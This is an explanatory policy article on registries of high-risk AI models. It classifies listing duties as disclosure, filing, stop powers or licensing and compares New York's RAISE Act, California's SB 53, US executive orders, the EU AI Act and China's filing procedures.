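# Disclosure and Licensing Duties in Registries of High-Risk AI Models

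## What is a registry of high-risk AI models, and what can listing require?

A registry of high-risk AI models is a list of AI models, or of the companies that develop them, that an authority keeps under a legal or voluntary scheme. Governments already keep lists of companies, medical devices, nuclear material and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Some lists require a company to fill in a form and keep it up to date, while others bar it from selling its product until an official has examined and approved it. Both arrangements can be called "registration", and *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that regulators do not clearly distinguish registering from licensing.

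Software engineers also use "model registry" to mean a private catalogue in which a company stores the models it has trained, numbers their versions and notes which version is running in which product. MLflow, an open-source tool, has a component of that name. Such a catalogue may help a company fill in a government form, but an entry in it has no legal effect of its own.

### The parts of a registry

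A government registry is defined by what it lists, its test for listing, who can read the entries, and which duties listing brings.

A registry may list models, developers, or both. The choice matters because a developer may release several versions of one model in a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed design for a national registry that would let a developer group related models into a family and keep information current only for the most capable members. Other proposals attach the duties to the company. A 2023 bill by the US senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which Guha and colleagues discuss, would have required dominant platform companies to obtain a licence to operate, based on their user numbers and sales rather than any particular model.

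A model must meet the listing criterion to go on the registry. Some proposals would list only the most advanced models, whatever people use them for. Others would list models used in sensitive fields such as law enforcement, even if they are less advanced. A developer may have to check its own model against the criterion and report it, or the authority may list the model on its own decision, which is known as designation.

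Entries can be public, confidential or a mixture. Customers, researchers and rivals can read public entries, while only officials see confidential ones, usually to protect trade secrets or because the content could help someone do harm. McKernon and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of the quantities and locations of nuclear material, which is mostly closed to outsiders. In the US database of approved drugs, anyone can look up a drug's approval status, but proprietary details such as clinical trial data stay closed. For AI models, McKernon and colleagues propose that only officials see the entries, but that anyone can search for a model and learn whether its developer has registered it.

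### Compute, evaluations and the frontier

Many listing criteria start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute serves as a proxy for the model's ability, which is harder to measure. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of hardware speed.) As a rule of thumb, the training compute of a typical language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from). A model with 1 trillion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

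A capability evaluation tries to test directly whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators define the behaviour that worries them and then try to elicit it, often by posing as a hostile user. The result depends partly on how hard they try, and it can go out of date because further training, better prompts or added software tools can raise a model's abilities after release.

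A frontier model is a general AI model among the most capable of its time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues define the term more narrowly in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), as a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they recommend have to begin before anyone knows what the model can do. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for a statute. US state laws instead use a threshold of more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

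### Four kinds of duty

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Friedman (1962) distinguished three levels of control over occupations. Under registration, people who do certain work must put their names on an official list, and the state cannot refuse anyone willing to sign. Under certification, the state vouches for a person's skill but lets others practise without the certificate, as with accountants in most American states at the time. Under licensing, a person must pass some test of competence before practising, and anyone who practises without a licence risks a fine or jail.

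Friedman's scale needs finer steps for AI models. His "registration" can mean either a duty to report an activity or a ban on the activity until it is reported. The scale also has no place for an authority that lets everyone start and intervenes afterwards. Four kinds of duty cover these cases better, ordered here by how much they let the state prevent, from least to most.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to give information to an authority or the public, but not to get approval. The state can punish silence or lies, but it cannot use the duty to keep a model off the market. A filing condition allows an activity only once the developer has filed a form, and the authority does not judge the activity's merits. A stop power lets an authority suspend or block a model after a finding of danger, even though the developer needed no permission to begin. The developer must obey the order. A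 licensing duty bans an activity unless an authority has given permission, which it can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw.

A law's label doesn't reliably indicate which of these it contains, so it helps to ask four questions about the text.

| | Does the law ban the activity until the developer does something? | Can the authority refuse? | Does it apply a safety standard? | Can it withdraw consent? |
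|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | No | No | No | No, it never gave any |
| Filing condition | Yes, until the developer files | No, if the form is complete | No | Not on grounds of safety |
| Stop power | No | Not in advance | Yes, when it intervenes | It gave none, but a stop order has the same effect |
| Licensing duty | Yes, until the authority agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Existing permits do not always fit one category. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl 2016) contrasts specific permits with general ones. For a specific permit, an agency gathers facts about one applicant's plans, deliberates, and issues a permit tailored to that applicant. For a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone whose activity fits may go ahead. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, adds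 that some general permits require notice to the regulator and others do not. For the applicant, a general permit with notice works much like a filing condition. But the agency can still attach conditions to the general approval, or withdraw it, if it finds good cause, so it may have the power to stop an activity that required only a notice.

### One developer under four regimes

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, finishes training a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 1 May. Training used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Calder's own capability evaluation shows that the model finds exploitable flaws in common software more often than its predecessor did. Suppose also that four countries each list any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and their laws differ only in what listing requires.

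In the country with a disclosure duty, Calder has to report within 30 days of release. It releases the model on 1 May and submits the amount of training compute, a description of the data and the evaluation results by the end of the month. An official who reads about the software flaws may ask questions, warn other agencies or argue for a new law, but she cannot take the model off the market. If Calder sends nothing, it commits an offence by failing to report, but the release remains lawful. McKernon and colleagues suggest setting fines as a percentage of annual turnover so that they also hurt large companies.

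Under a filing condition, the same report must arrive before 1 May. The registry office can return the form because a field is blank, but not because of what Calder wrote in it, so an honest account of the software flaws still gets a registration number. Without the form, though, the release itself is unlawful. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act works this way for people rather than models. According to Guha and colleagues, someone who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and may not carry on the covered activity without registering.

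If the authority has only a stop power, Calder can release the model on 1 May without asking for approval. In June the authority learns that attackers are using the model to break into hospitals. It makes the finding of danger that the statute requires and orders Calder to suspend access. Calder had no legal duty to act before the order, but ignoring the order breaks the law. The authority must discover and prove the danger itself, and the model stays on sale until the authority acts. A stop order also does little about copies that have already left the company. Anderljung and colleagues recount that after Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the parameters that make up the trained model) in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

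Under licensing, Calder must instead wait for the authority's approval before releasing its model. It applies in March, submitting its evaluation results and a description of its safeguards, which the authority compares with a safety standard. The authority may refuse the licence or grant it on condition that Calder checks its users' identities or restricts fine-tuning, the further training by which customers adapt a model. If the authority has not answered by 1 May, Calder still cannot release the model. If researchers find in August that the model is more dangerous than the application indicated, the authority can withdraw the licence.

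That is a licence to deploy. Anderljung and colleagues also consider a licence to develop, which Calder would have needed before it trained the model. Since there would be no model to test yet, this licence would have to depend on what an applicant can show beforehand, such as its protection against theft and its assessment of the risks of the planned training run. As a precedent, Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them.

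The labels on real laws can obscure these distinctions. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs each pesticide's costs and benefits before approving the registration, so the scheme is a licence in every way that matters to an applicant. A duty can also become more demanding without any change in wording. Guha and colleagues observe that a disclosure requirement with extraordinary costs operates as a licensing scheme or a ban, since few companies can meet it. Calder would have a similar problem if the filing country's form required the result of a test that nobody yet knew how to run. The registry office would have no power to refuse the application, but Calder would still be unable to release its model lawfully.

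### Where the idea came from

New York City listed its agencies' algorithmic tools under a 2019 mayoral order. The proposal for a national registry of large AI models came in July 2023, when others were calling for licences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed licensing in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Microsoft wanted licences for large models and the data centres that host them.

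In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published on 12 July, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that governments start by gathering basic information through a registry. They thought licensing could follow where it was needed. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, was advising OpenAI on policy at the time. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. The threshold for registration would be slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. Developers would confidentially report the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their models, without handing over the models or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

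This is a filing condition under the four questions, because the ban lasts only until the developer files, and the proposal contains no safety standard and no ground for refusing an honest and complete entry. The answer on withdrawal is less clear, because the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure would be de-registration. That would take the product off the market, since nobody may use an unregistered model.

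Hadfield also worked on the longer design that McKernon and colleagues published in 2024, which keeps licensing out of the registry but lets governments build a separate licensing scheme on top of it. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 instead combined registration and licensing. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have registered with an independent oversight body and obtained their licences from it, and the registration information would have formed part of the licence application.

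## What do existing lists of AI models and developers require?

New York has adopted the ban that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023, which applies until a developer registers, but developers will have to hand over almost none of the information the three wanted. California requires publications from developers similar to those New York requires, but it doesn't keep a list. The European Union lists models and can intervene after their release. In China, a company must file and then wait before it can offer the public a chatbot.

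### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The registration duty is in a single section, which Public.Law reproduces as *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The section bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, in whole or in part, unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the scheme's running costs.

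The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that enacted the final version, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The company need not be headquartered in New York, and universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

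The disclosure statement gives the developer's identity, every name under which it does business, the addresses of its head office and each New York office, and three people officials can contact. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own at least half of it, and there will often be no such owner. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details.

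None of these items describes a model. Suppose that Calder, the fictional company from the earlier example, had revenue of $600 million last year. It would file its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and could then release its model in New York. The statement has no field for the model's training compute (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) or its skill at finding software flaws. If Calder's revenue had been $400 million, it would not have to file for the same model.

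New York does collect information about models, but under other sections of the Act. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them. Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Developers of either size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

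These duties follow from the Act's definitions and apply whether or not a developer is on the list. A large developer that never files must still submit the reports, and a smaller one must submit some of them even though it never appears on the list. The list provides a public record of who has accepted that the law applies to them, and gives officials someone to contact.

Section 1428 is a filing condition under the four questions, because it bans the activity until the developer files. It gives the office in charge no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement, sets no safety standard for filing, and provides no way to withdraw a registration because a model has turned out to be dangerous. Elsewhere, the Act requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it wrote for itself, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't, but an adequate framework is not a condition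 of filing. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not include this ban.

The office could make the filing more demanding, because section 1428 requires the statement to contain all the information the office asks for. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the office has broad power to make rules and may add reporting or publication requirements. If it asked for training compute and evaluation results, New York's registry would look much more like the 2023 proposal, though the office would still have no ground for rejecting an honest answer it disliked.

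The penalty for not filing is small. After notice and a hearing, the office may charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any assessment the developer owes. A full year of these daily charges comes to $365,000, which is about 0.07 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. McKernon and colleagues, by contrast, recommend fines that rise with turnover. A developer that files but does not pay its assessment owes only the unpaid amount under this section.

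Larger penalties might also apply. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a document that the Act requires, and a disclosure statement could arguably count as one. However, the *New York RAISE Act* guide (National Law Review) treats the two penalties as distinct provisions, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. The clause that penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing is also unclear, because the Act defines large frontier developers but not large frontier models.

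It is also unclear whether the state could make an unregistered developer stop operating. Section 1428 provides only for money penalties, but the Act preserves remedies under other laws, and New York's Attorney General has a general power to ask a court to stop repeated illegal conduct in business. No court has yet considered whether that power would support an order against a frontier model whose developer had only failed to file a form.

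New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register. On 17 November the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring for it was under way.

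Hochul also announced a state research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. Its tests may embarrass a developer or persuade the legislature to act, but models do not have to pass them before release.

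### California and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's legislators brought their Act close to it. According to Morrison Foerster, both laws define frontier models and large developers in the same way and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York gives them 72 hours. California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation and, unlike New York's Act, protects employees who report dangers.

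California has no equivalent of section 1428. Developers don't have to file a statement of their identity and owners, and the state doesn't publish a list of the developers the law covers. To find out whether a company counts as a large frontier developer, an outsider has to look for its framework online or estimate its revenue and training compute. If the company publishes nothing, the outsider may not be able to tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. A list like New York's makes this a little easier, because people can see that a well-known developer is missing and ask why.

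SB 53 imposes a disclosure duty with an early deadline, since developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release a model. The deadline brings the law closer to a filing condition, but a developer that releases a model without its report has broken only the duty to publish. Illinois will have similar requirements from the start of 2027, along with independent audits of developers' compliance, as The Paypers reports.

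The federal government required reports for less than fifteen months, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Companies training or planning to train the largest models had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry.

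In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Each quarter a company would have notified the bureau if it planned a covered training run within the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. This was a confidential disclosure duty. Officials would have learned of a model before it existed, but neither the order nor the proposed rule required the company to wait for their response before training or releasing it. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

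His own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to models before release, and it expressly states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Because a developer that declines breaks no duty, the order falls outside all four kinds. Officials may learn more about a model from early access than from a form, since they can run their own tests. But the order gives them no way to obtain access from a developer that declines, and that developer's model may be the one they most need to see.

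### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lists models rather than developers, and it requires more from the developers of listed models than from others. The list covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training compute passes a threshold, or if the European Commission designates it.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider (the Act's word for the company that places a model on the market) to notify the Commission within two weeks. That period starts when the model meets the capability condition or, if earlier, when it becomes known that the model will meet it. Recital 112, part of the Act's official explanation, repeats this rule. The earlier start makes sense for a threshold based on compute, since a company reserves its chips months ahead and can estimate how many operations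 a training run will take. Calder would probably have to notify the Commission before its training run ended on 1 March.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument as too weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also use criteria in an annex to the Act to designate a model without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission has explained in its published answers to common questions that a model's autonomy and use of software tools can be decisive. A provider can ask for reassessment six months after a designation, but only with new and detailed reasons.

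Article 52 lets the Commission refuse a developer's request to be excluded from the class, but it doesn't let the Commission block a release. Calder could notify the Commission in February, argue that its model is harmless, get no reply, and still release the model on 1 May, provided it met the duties that come with the class.

Article 55 sets out those duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might, and assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The provider must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders.

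Reporting is a small part of what Article 55 requires. The provider must also make the model safer, so a company could disclose everything it knew and still break the law by leaving a serious risk alone. This duty of conduct doesn't fit neatly into the four kinds, which concern what a developer must tell the state and whether it needs consent. The provider judges its own compliance first, and the authority may disagree later. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Act's text as amended in July 2026, a provider can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice or a European standard. Otherwise it has to show the Commission that some other means is adequate.

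The code makes the arrangement somewhat more like a filing condition for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. They agree to give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, assessing the risks and explaining why they consider them acceptable. The office doesn't approve the report before release, but it has the company's reasoning on file if it later objects.

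The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with the $365,000 a year it would risk by not filing in New York.

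Article 93 goes furthest, letting the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can do this only when it finds it necessary, and a provider that doesn't comply can face a fine. The Commission notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so even its basic duties do not yet apply to some older models.

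Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first edition, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content. It also described new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but did not mention a list of models. Unofficial lists can't establish which models belong on the official one, because outsiders can estimate a model's training compute but don't know whether the provider has notified the Commission or persuaded it not to classify the model as having systemic risk.

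Any delay in publishing the list would not free providers from their duties. As in New York, those duties arise when a model meets the legal test, and the list only records the result. The list's absence matters more to businesses that build products on these models, and to researchers and journalists, because without it they can't see which models the Commission regards as the riskiest or which providers have persuaded it to make an exception.

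A separate EU database covers high-risk AI *systems*, meaning products used for sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or decides who can get a loan. These may run on modest models that no frontier law would cover. Providers of most such systems must register themselves and the system before placing it on the market. Much of the database will be public, but entries on policing and migration will go into a restricted section.

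This registration is a filing condition. The Act sets substantive standards for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and good-quality data, but for most systems the provider checks its own product against the standards and then files. Some biometric systems first need an assessment by an outside body. That process resembles licensing, although the approval comes from the assessor, not the database. None of this applies yet, because the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

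The Omnibus also reopened the question of who has to register. A provider may conclude that its system, though it falls within a sensitive area, is not high-risk, for instance because it only carries out a narrow clerical task. The original Act still required the provider to register the system, so officials could see who had claimed the exemption and check the claim. The Commission's answers to common questions explain that its Omnibus proposal aimed to reduce this burden. What such a provider still has to file depends on the final regulation, which Parliament and the Council of member states negotiated after the proposal. Without some entry for exempted systems, an authority would have to find wrongly exempted ones itself, with no record that the provider had considered the matter.

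### China

China began listing algorithms in 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China now runs two filing procedures, and officials call both *bei'an*, which means putting something on record.

The older procedure covers recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed, and later rules extended it to software that generates text and images. It applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under the 2022 provisions, a company must file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a report assessing the algorithm's safety, and the text it proposes to make public within ten working days after starting a service. If the materials are complete, the regulator has thirty working days to record them, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it does not record them and gives its reasons. The company must display the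 number on its website or app.

On paper this is a disclosure duty, and a lighter one than New York's, because the form is due only after the service has launched. The provisions allow the regulator to reject an incomplete filing, but not to reject a complete one because it objects to the algorithm. The regulator can also cancel a filing that the company obtained with false materials.

The second procedure covers generative AI services, which have been subject to Interim Measures since August 2023. The text of the Measures adds little, requiring a provider whose service can shape opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. In practice, the regulator has built a separate and much more demanding process on this requirement.

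In China, a company tests a chatbot against a technical standard before launching it. The version that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords to block and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of the chatbot's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions that it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot evade every political topic. Many of the tests concern political content, and the first category of risks in the standard is violations of "core socialist values".

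The company then sends the regulator's provincial office its assessment, keyword list, test questions, rules for labelling training data and user agreement. The provincial office reviews the file and may run its own tests on the model before passing the case to the national office in Beijing. If the national office agrees, it adds the service to a published list, and the company displays the model's name and filing number. A business that builds an app on somebody else's filed model follows an easier process and registers the app with the provincial office.

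By the end of 2024 the regulator had recorded 302 generative AI services, 238 of them during that year, and by the end of March 2025 the total was 346. It adds entries in batches. The counts cover only successful applications, so they don't show how many companies failed, gave up or changed their models to succeed.

Whether this amounts to permission depends on whether officials can refuse a number to a company that files a complete application for a model they dislike. The wording of the Interim Measures suggests that they cannot, but several features of the process suggest that they can. The application form is labelled as a filing for "going online", which places it before launch, whereas the 2022 provisions place the filing after. The technical standard has pass marks. Companies also behave as if they need approval. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open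 it to the general public until 31 August, when several Chinese companies launched their chatbots at once after the regulator had cleared them. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first review for reasons that were not very clear, and had passed at the second attempt after months of adjustments.

One employee's account is weak evidence of how the regulator treats everyone, but it fits the other evidence well. For a public chatbot, the procedure works as a licence because the provider must wait while officials judge the service against a standard, and they can withhold the number. Officials can also order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

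China has a legal reason to call its requirement a filing rather than a licence. The Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 does not allow ministries to create new licences by their own rules, and the Interim Measures are such rules. The same law normally entitles licence applicants to a decision within 20 working days, written reasons for a refusal, and information about how to challenge it. A company whose filing stalls can't easily claim these protections, because formally nobody has refused it a licence. Calling the requirement a filing may therefore leave applicants worse off than an explicit licensing system would.

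The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without filing, while the provider of a small public chatbot has to file if the chatbot can influence public opinion. By contrast, American frontier laws cover only the most capable models.

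### The answers side by side

The table answers the four questions for each scheme. It lists China's rules for algorithms separately from its practice for generative AI services because the answers differ, although both go by the same name.

| Scheme | Does it ban the activity until the developer does something? | Can the authority refuse? | Does it apply a safety standard? | Can it withdraw consent? | Kind of duty |
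|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, until the developer files and pays | No | No | No | Filing condition |
| California, SB 53 | No, though a report is due by release | No | Only the developer's own framework | No, it gives none | Disclosure duty |
| US federal reporting under the 2023 order (revoked January 2025) | No | No | No | No, it gave none | Disclosure duty |
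| US Executive Order 14409 | No | No | None that developers must meet | No, it gives none | None, access is voluntary |
| EU, models with systemic risk | No | Only a request to leave the class | Yes, and the provider applies it first | It gives none, but it can restrict or recall a model | Disclosure duty, duties of conduct and a stop power |
| EU database of high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, until the provider registers | No | Yes, but the provider usually checks its own compliance | Registration gives no consent, but authorities can act against unsafe systems | Filing condition |
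| China, algorithm filing | No, the form is due after launch | Only if the materials are incomplete | A self-assessment | It can cancel a filing based on false materials | Disclosure duty |
| China, public generative AI services | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes, it can suspend the service | Licensing duty in effect |

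## What is the case for disclosure alone?

China's procedure for public chatbots is the only AI scheme now in force that makes a developer wait while officials judge its model. McKernon and colleagues argue that a registry should have no such step. Under their design, developers would have to register a frontier model before the public could use it, but the purpose of registration would be to collect information.

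### The argument against a licence in the registry

When McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024, officials depended mostly on what developers chose to tell them about their most advanced models. This made it hard to foresee dangers or to work out which companies a new rule would affect. A model registry would give officials the kind of basic information they already have about other industries. Makers of food, drugs and chemicals must at least identify themselves and their products, and even an ordinary company register names someone who can receive legal papers if anyone sues the company. The people running a model registry would also learn about the technology, so McKernon and colleagues want governments to run it themselves instead of contracting it out.

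Supporters of disclosure alone accepted that licences work in mature industries, where people understand the risks and know which precautions reduce them, but they did not think AI had reached that point. Tests for dangerous capabilities, laboratory security and incident reporting were all still developing, so an authority that based licences on them would enforce rules whose effects nobody understood well. It could reject a harmless model and approve a dangerous one. Licensing would also cost the authority and developers more than a registry would, and it would delay releases.

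McKernon and colleagues would keep mandatory safety standards out of the registry for the same reasons, even standards enforced only after release. They also expected AI companies to oppose licensing more strongly than disclosure. Events in the United States have since given that prediction some support. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June 2026 order on voluntary access to models, then issued the version that rules out mandatory licensing.

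McKernon and colleagues conclude that governments should collect information first and create licences through a separate scheme if the evidence supports them. The licensing office could then use the registry to find the models that need licences. But they also say that once vetted evaluations exist, developers should have to supply them to register, and that risk assessments should gradually become a condition of public release. Following this advice would move a registry some way towards licensing, because developers could not lawfully release a model without running the required tests.

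### What developers would report, and who would check

Officials would learn far more from the entry than from New York's disclosure statement. Besides its name, address and contacts, a developer would report each model's size in parameters, its training compute, and the amount, type and origin of its training data. The developer would outline the model's architecture, the hardware used to train it and the security protecting it. It would also state which parts of the model it had released openly, since nobody can recall a model once others hold copies. It would explain in a few plain sentences what the model does, and describe how it watches for misuse after release and what would make it respond. The developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

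Developers would also have to describe the evaluations they had run, with their methods, scores and any successful attempts to get past the safeguards. Calder, the fictional company, would report its finding about software flaws. Developers would not have to run any particular test, which keeps the burden low because they would mostly report what they already know. However, a developer that tests little would have little to report.

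McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers to enforce the duty. A business that used a covered model would have to check that the developer had registered it, and could be fined for failing to. Officials would give each model an identifier that anyone could look up. Banks already have to verify who their customers are, and American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before dispensing controlled drugs. If Calder failed to register its model, a phone maker would have a reason to buy from someone else, and Calder might lose more from that than from any fine. McKernon and colleagues expect this to work best between businesses, because prosecuting individual chatbot users would waste public money.

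The fines for developers would rise with annual turnover, since a fixed sum that hurt a large company could ruin an academic team. The proposal cites the precedent of Pfizer, which paid $2.3 billion, about 4.6 per cent of its turnover, in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses. It leaves the percentage for AI developers open. At 2 per cent, Calder would owe $12 million on turnover of $600 million, about 33 times what it would owe in New York for a full year without filing.

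### Why the entries would be closed

Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 that governments, but not the public, should see the registry entries. They thought companies would innovate more if the law protected some commercial details, and they contrasted their plan with the EU's draft AI Act, which at the time would have put details of models like the one behind ChatGPT in a public database. They also thought it undemocratic that only company executives, who answer to shareholders, knew enough to decide how quickly such models should spread. They meant confidential reporting to bring elected governments into those decisions without exposing trade secrets to rivals.

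McKernon and colleagues add safety reasons. The location of a data centre, or the names of people with access to a model, could help a thief or saboteur. Test results could show a malicious user where a model's safeguards are weak. Developers who learned of each other's progress might also neglect safety to catch up.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the idea a more general basis. She borrows the term "legibility" from James Scott, who argued that states need records of land and people before they can tax or rule them. Most technologies are fairly legible to regulators, who can buy a car and crash it or use public science to predict how a medical device will behave. But a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, too much for academic researchers to reproduce, and the company keeps the data on how it behaves with millions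 of users. Hadfield therefore wants the registration threshold set where the state's knowledge ends, whether or not anyone has shown that models above it are dangerous.

Her paper also gives the registry a stronger power than the 2023 proposal did. In that proposal, de-registration was a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Hadfield now suggests that the government could suspend registrations when it detects a serious enough risk, for example because one developer reports a dangerous capability that others have not yet tested for. Buyers' systems might check a model's status every time they used it, so a suspension could halt sales quickly. Officials would have to decide how much danger justifies a suspension, and for that they would need some of the standards that the registry was supposed to do without.

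Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a plan to produce those standards through a "regulatory market". The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a non-state group to develop a bioweapon than existing tools do. Private firms would compete to turn that outcome into tests and requirements, and each developer would choose a firm and meet its requirements. The government would license these firms rather than the models, and would have to keep checking that their methods achieved the outcome.

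### Are the standards still too immature?

Regulators have more tools than they did in 2024, including the EU's code of practice and the audits that Illinois will soon require. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Officials can increasingly ask whether a company followed a specific written procedure.

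But following a procedure does not establish that a model is safe enough to release. A drug company can draw on established science to decide which risks to test for and how to analyse a trial. Hadfield wrote in February 2026 that red-teaming, by contrast, was still largely improvised and changed with each generation of models, and that governments had been unable to specify how to do it or what result was acceptable. In November, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) identified a similar problem in EU enforcement. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Their definitions are hard to compare, and the law does not require them to disclose these decisions as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating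 them.

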